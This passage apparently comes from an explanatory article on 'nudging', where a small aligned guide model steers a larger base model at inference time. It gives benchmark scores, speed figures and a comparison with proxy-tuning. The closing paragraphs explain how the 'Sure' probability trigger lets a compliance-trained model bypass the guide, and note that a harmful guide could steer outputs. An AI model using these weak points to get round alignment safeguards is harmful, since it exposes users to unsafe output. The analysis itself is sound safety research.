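| Llama 2 | 48.0 | 53.2 | 58.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 65.9 | 61.2 | 70.9 |
| OLMo | 36.9 | 36.3 | 42.0 |

Proxy-tuning was better than plain averaging for Llama 2 but not for the other two families, so subtracting the untuned guide doesn't always help. Nudging's advantage probably comes from leaving the target's predictions unchanged at most steps. In most tests, about 10% of the tokens came from the guide, and these were largely openings, list numbers and transitions such as "So, let's". Results improved a lot with a larger target but little with a larger guide.

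Nudging also added little overhead. With caching, Llama 2 70B guided by the 7B chat model ran at 87% of its normal speed. Unlike proxy-tuning, nudging doesn't need an untuned copy of the guide.

The trigger is a weak point for safety. In the example, the target gives "Sure" a probability of 0.60, which is above the usual threshold, so the program writes "Sure" without consulting the guide. A higher threshold would bring in the guide here, but a specialist that has learned to comply may give "Sure" a far higher probability. Chawla and colleagues argue that Nudging fails on such models because it needs the target to be somewhat cautious already, though they report no direct test.

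Fei and colleagues found that GPT-4o rated guided models much safer than untuned ones on a set of safety prompts. The guided models had never been trained to comply with harmful requests, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work on a specialist model. Fei and colleagues also warn that the method works with any guide, including a small model trained to produce harmful text.
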